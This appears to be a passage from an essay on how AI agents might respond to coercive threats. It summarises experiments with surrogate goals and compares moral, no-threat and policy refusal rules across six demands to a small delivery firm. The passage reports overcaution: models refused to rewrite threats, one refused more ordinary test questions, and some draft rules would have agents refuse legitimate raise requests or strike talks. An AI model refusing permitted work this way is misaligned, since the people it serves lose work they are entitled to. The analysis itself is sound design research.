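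- **Three steps with a trained translator:** This works in the same way, but a fine-tuned model does the rewriting.

The three-step method uses separate conversations so that the model making the final decision is given only an ordinary threat. If the conversation showed that the threat was a surrogate, the model might refuse on the grounds that no real harm would follow, and Alice would then have a reason to go back to the button.

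To measure success, the researchers ran each scenario 20 times and compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, the three-step method was almost as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats, so the three-step method produced usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

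A surrogate goal could have side effects if the agent started protecting banknotes everywhere, for instance by campaigning against an artist who burns them in protest. The researchers checked this with 1,216 scenarios in which someone could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. These are the approximate changes in how often the models acted to save the money:

| Method | Change in behaviour |
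|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10 points |

The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus score much lower on standard ability tests, apparently mostly because it refused more questions. GPT-4's scores did not drop. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these tests. The researchers favour the three-step method because it handles surrogate threats almost as well as fine-tuning does and changes other behaviour the least.

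GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were at least two years old when the paper came out, and the fine-tuning dates from April 2024. Newer models might follow the simple prompt much better, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for them. In the experiments, the models could also only give in or not, whereas a real agent could call the police or make a counter-offer.

### Recognising a threat

In the first of the three steps, the model still has to detect threats. The instructions define a coercive threat as one agent intimidating another to gain something, excluding natural hazards such as earthquakes. The model must determine whether the message contains such a threat, whether the threat involves literally burning banknotes, and whether the notes belong to the threatener.

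A threat to burn money is fairly easy to recognize, because people seldom burn their own banknotes except to put pressure on someone. A general refusal rule has to deal with harms that people cause for many reasons. The instructions for responding to ordinary threats show the difficulty, because their examples of effective threats include a hacker who will publish a company's customer data, an employee who will resign unless he gets a reasonable raise, and a competitor who will open a store nearby unless he gets a discount.

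Grouping these together does little harm in the experiments, because the model compares what it would lose by giving in with what it would lose by refusing. But an agent told to refuse everything on the list would turn down a valued employee's request for a raise.

Models seem able to recognise a blunt threat. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that when a model refused a request after a threat, it usually named the coercion and disregarded it. This finding doesn't show how a model would classify the employee. *How LLMs distinguish threats from offers*, by Julia Karbing, Philip Torr and Lewis Hammond, is about how models reason about such cases. Smith and colleagues list it as forthcoming in 2026.

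### Three draft rules and six demands

Here is one possible rule for each of the main tests:

- **Moral rule:** Refuse a demand if the other party has no right to do what it says it will do.
- **No-threat rule:** Refuse a demand if the other party would not have caused the harm had it been unable to make demands.
- **Policy rule:** Refuse a demand if your user would do better by being known to refuse it than by being known to pay it. If the demand is a price, assume that refusing it means no deal.

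If a threat-refusal rule doesn't require the agent to refuse a demand, the agent still doesn't have to accept it. The agent treats the demand as ordinary business and can pay, haggle or decline.

Now suppose Bob runs a small delivery firm, and his agent receives six messages:

1. His fuel supplier will stop deliveries unless he pays 10% more, which other customers will pay.
2. His drivers' union will lawfully strike on Monday unless wages rise.
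3. A safety regulator will fine him $5,000 unless he replaces the worn brakes on his vans.
4. A lender will repossess a van worth $15,000 unless he pays $2,000 that he owes on it.
5. A hacker will publish his customers' addresses unless he pays $10,000.
6. A program that nobody can stop will delete records worth $10,000 at noon unless $1,000 arrives. Its maker would have released it whatever Bob's policy.

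| | Moral rule | No-threat rule | Policy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rise | Let through | Let through | Let through |
| Strike notice | Let through | Refuse | Refuse if the union strikes only where it expects to win |
| Regulator's fine | Let through | Refuse if fines exist only to enforce demands | Let through if the regulator fines every offender |
| Repossession notice | Let through | Let through | Let through |
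| Extortion demand | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse if the hacker picks victims who are likely to pay |
| Automated demand | Refuse | Refuse | Let through |

The moral rule gives the answers most people would expect for the first five demands. It gives the wrong answer for the automated one, where Bob loses $10,000 instead of $1,000. It also requires the agent to know a lot of law. If the union skipped a legally required ballot, the strike is unlawful, and the agent will refuse to discuss a stoppage that a small raise might have ended. The agent also needs to know the terms of Bob's contracts, because it should refuse the same message from the supplier if Bob has a contract for fuel at the old price.

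The rule also allows lawful pressure, as in the example of the shop across the road from Bob's. If someone planned to open a rival delivery firm only so that Bob would pay her not to open it, the agent would negotiate with her.

The no-threat rule applies to her, but it also applies to nearly every strike. The drivers lose wages by striking and would presumably come to work if they couldn't ask for anything. An employer whose agent refused all strike notices couldn't bargain with a union. Fines raise a similar problem. Bob should replace the worn brakes either way, but the agent's response depends on why the regulator issues fines. A regulator that issues them only to get brakes replaced would have no reason to fine anyone if it couldn't make demands, so the agent refuses. The agent lets the demand through if the regulator would punish worn brakes anyway.

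The policy rule calls for negotiating with a union that strikes regardless of the employer's reputation, but refusing one that chooses employers who give in. Unions would learn to strike first and negotiate afterwards, which is expensive for everybody.

The policy rule does worst with a regulator that has too few inspectors. If the regulator mostly pursues firms that settle quickly, Bob does better by becoming known for fighting every fine, so the rule tells his agent to ignore the demand about the brakes. This happens because the rule counts only Bob's losses, while the risk falls on other people on the road. The opposite problem can arise with the hacker. If he sends everyone the same demand, Bob's reputation makes no difference, so the agent may pay. A rule that counted the interests of everyone using the same model might well tell it to refuse.

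We could combine two of the rules by letting through any demand backed by something the other party has a right to do, and applying the policy rule to the rest. The agent would then negotiate with the union, replace the brakes, pay the lender and pay the automated demand, while refusing a hacker who picks his victims. This handles the six messages better than any single rule. But the agent has to judge both the other party's rights and how that party would probably respond to a refuser, and the combined rule still lets through the demand from the woman with the rival delivery firm.

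The agent can't directly observe most of these facts, and the other party has reasons to lie about them. A lender can produce a loan agreement, so a claim of right is often fairly easy to check. A hacker who says he already has a buyer for the addresses, or that he attacks everyone regardless of reputation, can offer much less proof. The moral rule therefore has a practical advantage wherever the law is clear, even though it is less informative about which demands Bob can deter.

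### When the agent can't tell

If the agent refuses every unclear demand, Bob will lose $10,000 whenever a harm of that size was coming anyway and $1,000 would have prevented it. But paying every unclear demand will teach people that they can get money from Bob by making their demands unclear.

Many developers would probably have the AI system ask a person instead. Suppose this costs $50 in staff time and a mistaken refusal would cost $9,000. For the current demand alone, asking is worthwhile if it has more than about a 0.6% chance of preventing that mistake, provided the person answers before the deadline. If a demand arrives at 3 a.m. and expires at 4 a.m., referring it to a person may amount to refusing it unless Bob pays someone to work overnight.

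Referral also changes the policy threateners face. Alice profits from making demands if she has more than a one in three chance of being paid. Suppose the agent refers 40% of her demands to Bob and refuses the rest, and Bob pays three quarters of those he sees. Alice gets paid 30% of the time, so she has no reason to make demands. If she words them more ambiguously and the agent refers 60% to Bob, she gets paid 45% of the time and makes a profit.

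Bob could reduce this problem by answering only factual questions and leaving the decision to the rule. The agent might ask whether he owes the lender $2,000, or whether the supplier has other customers, but not whether he wants to pay. This keeps the policy more predictable, provided Bob answers honestly. He may be tempted not to, since he will usually know which answer makes the agent pay. When an unstoppable program is due to delete his records at noon, he probably wants to pay.
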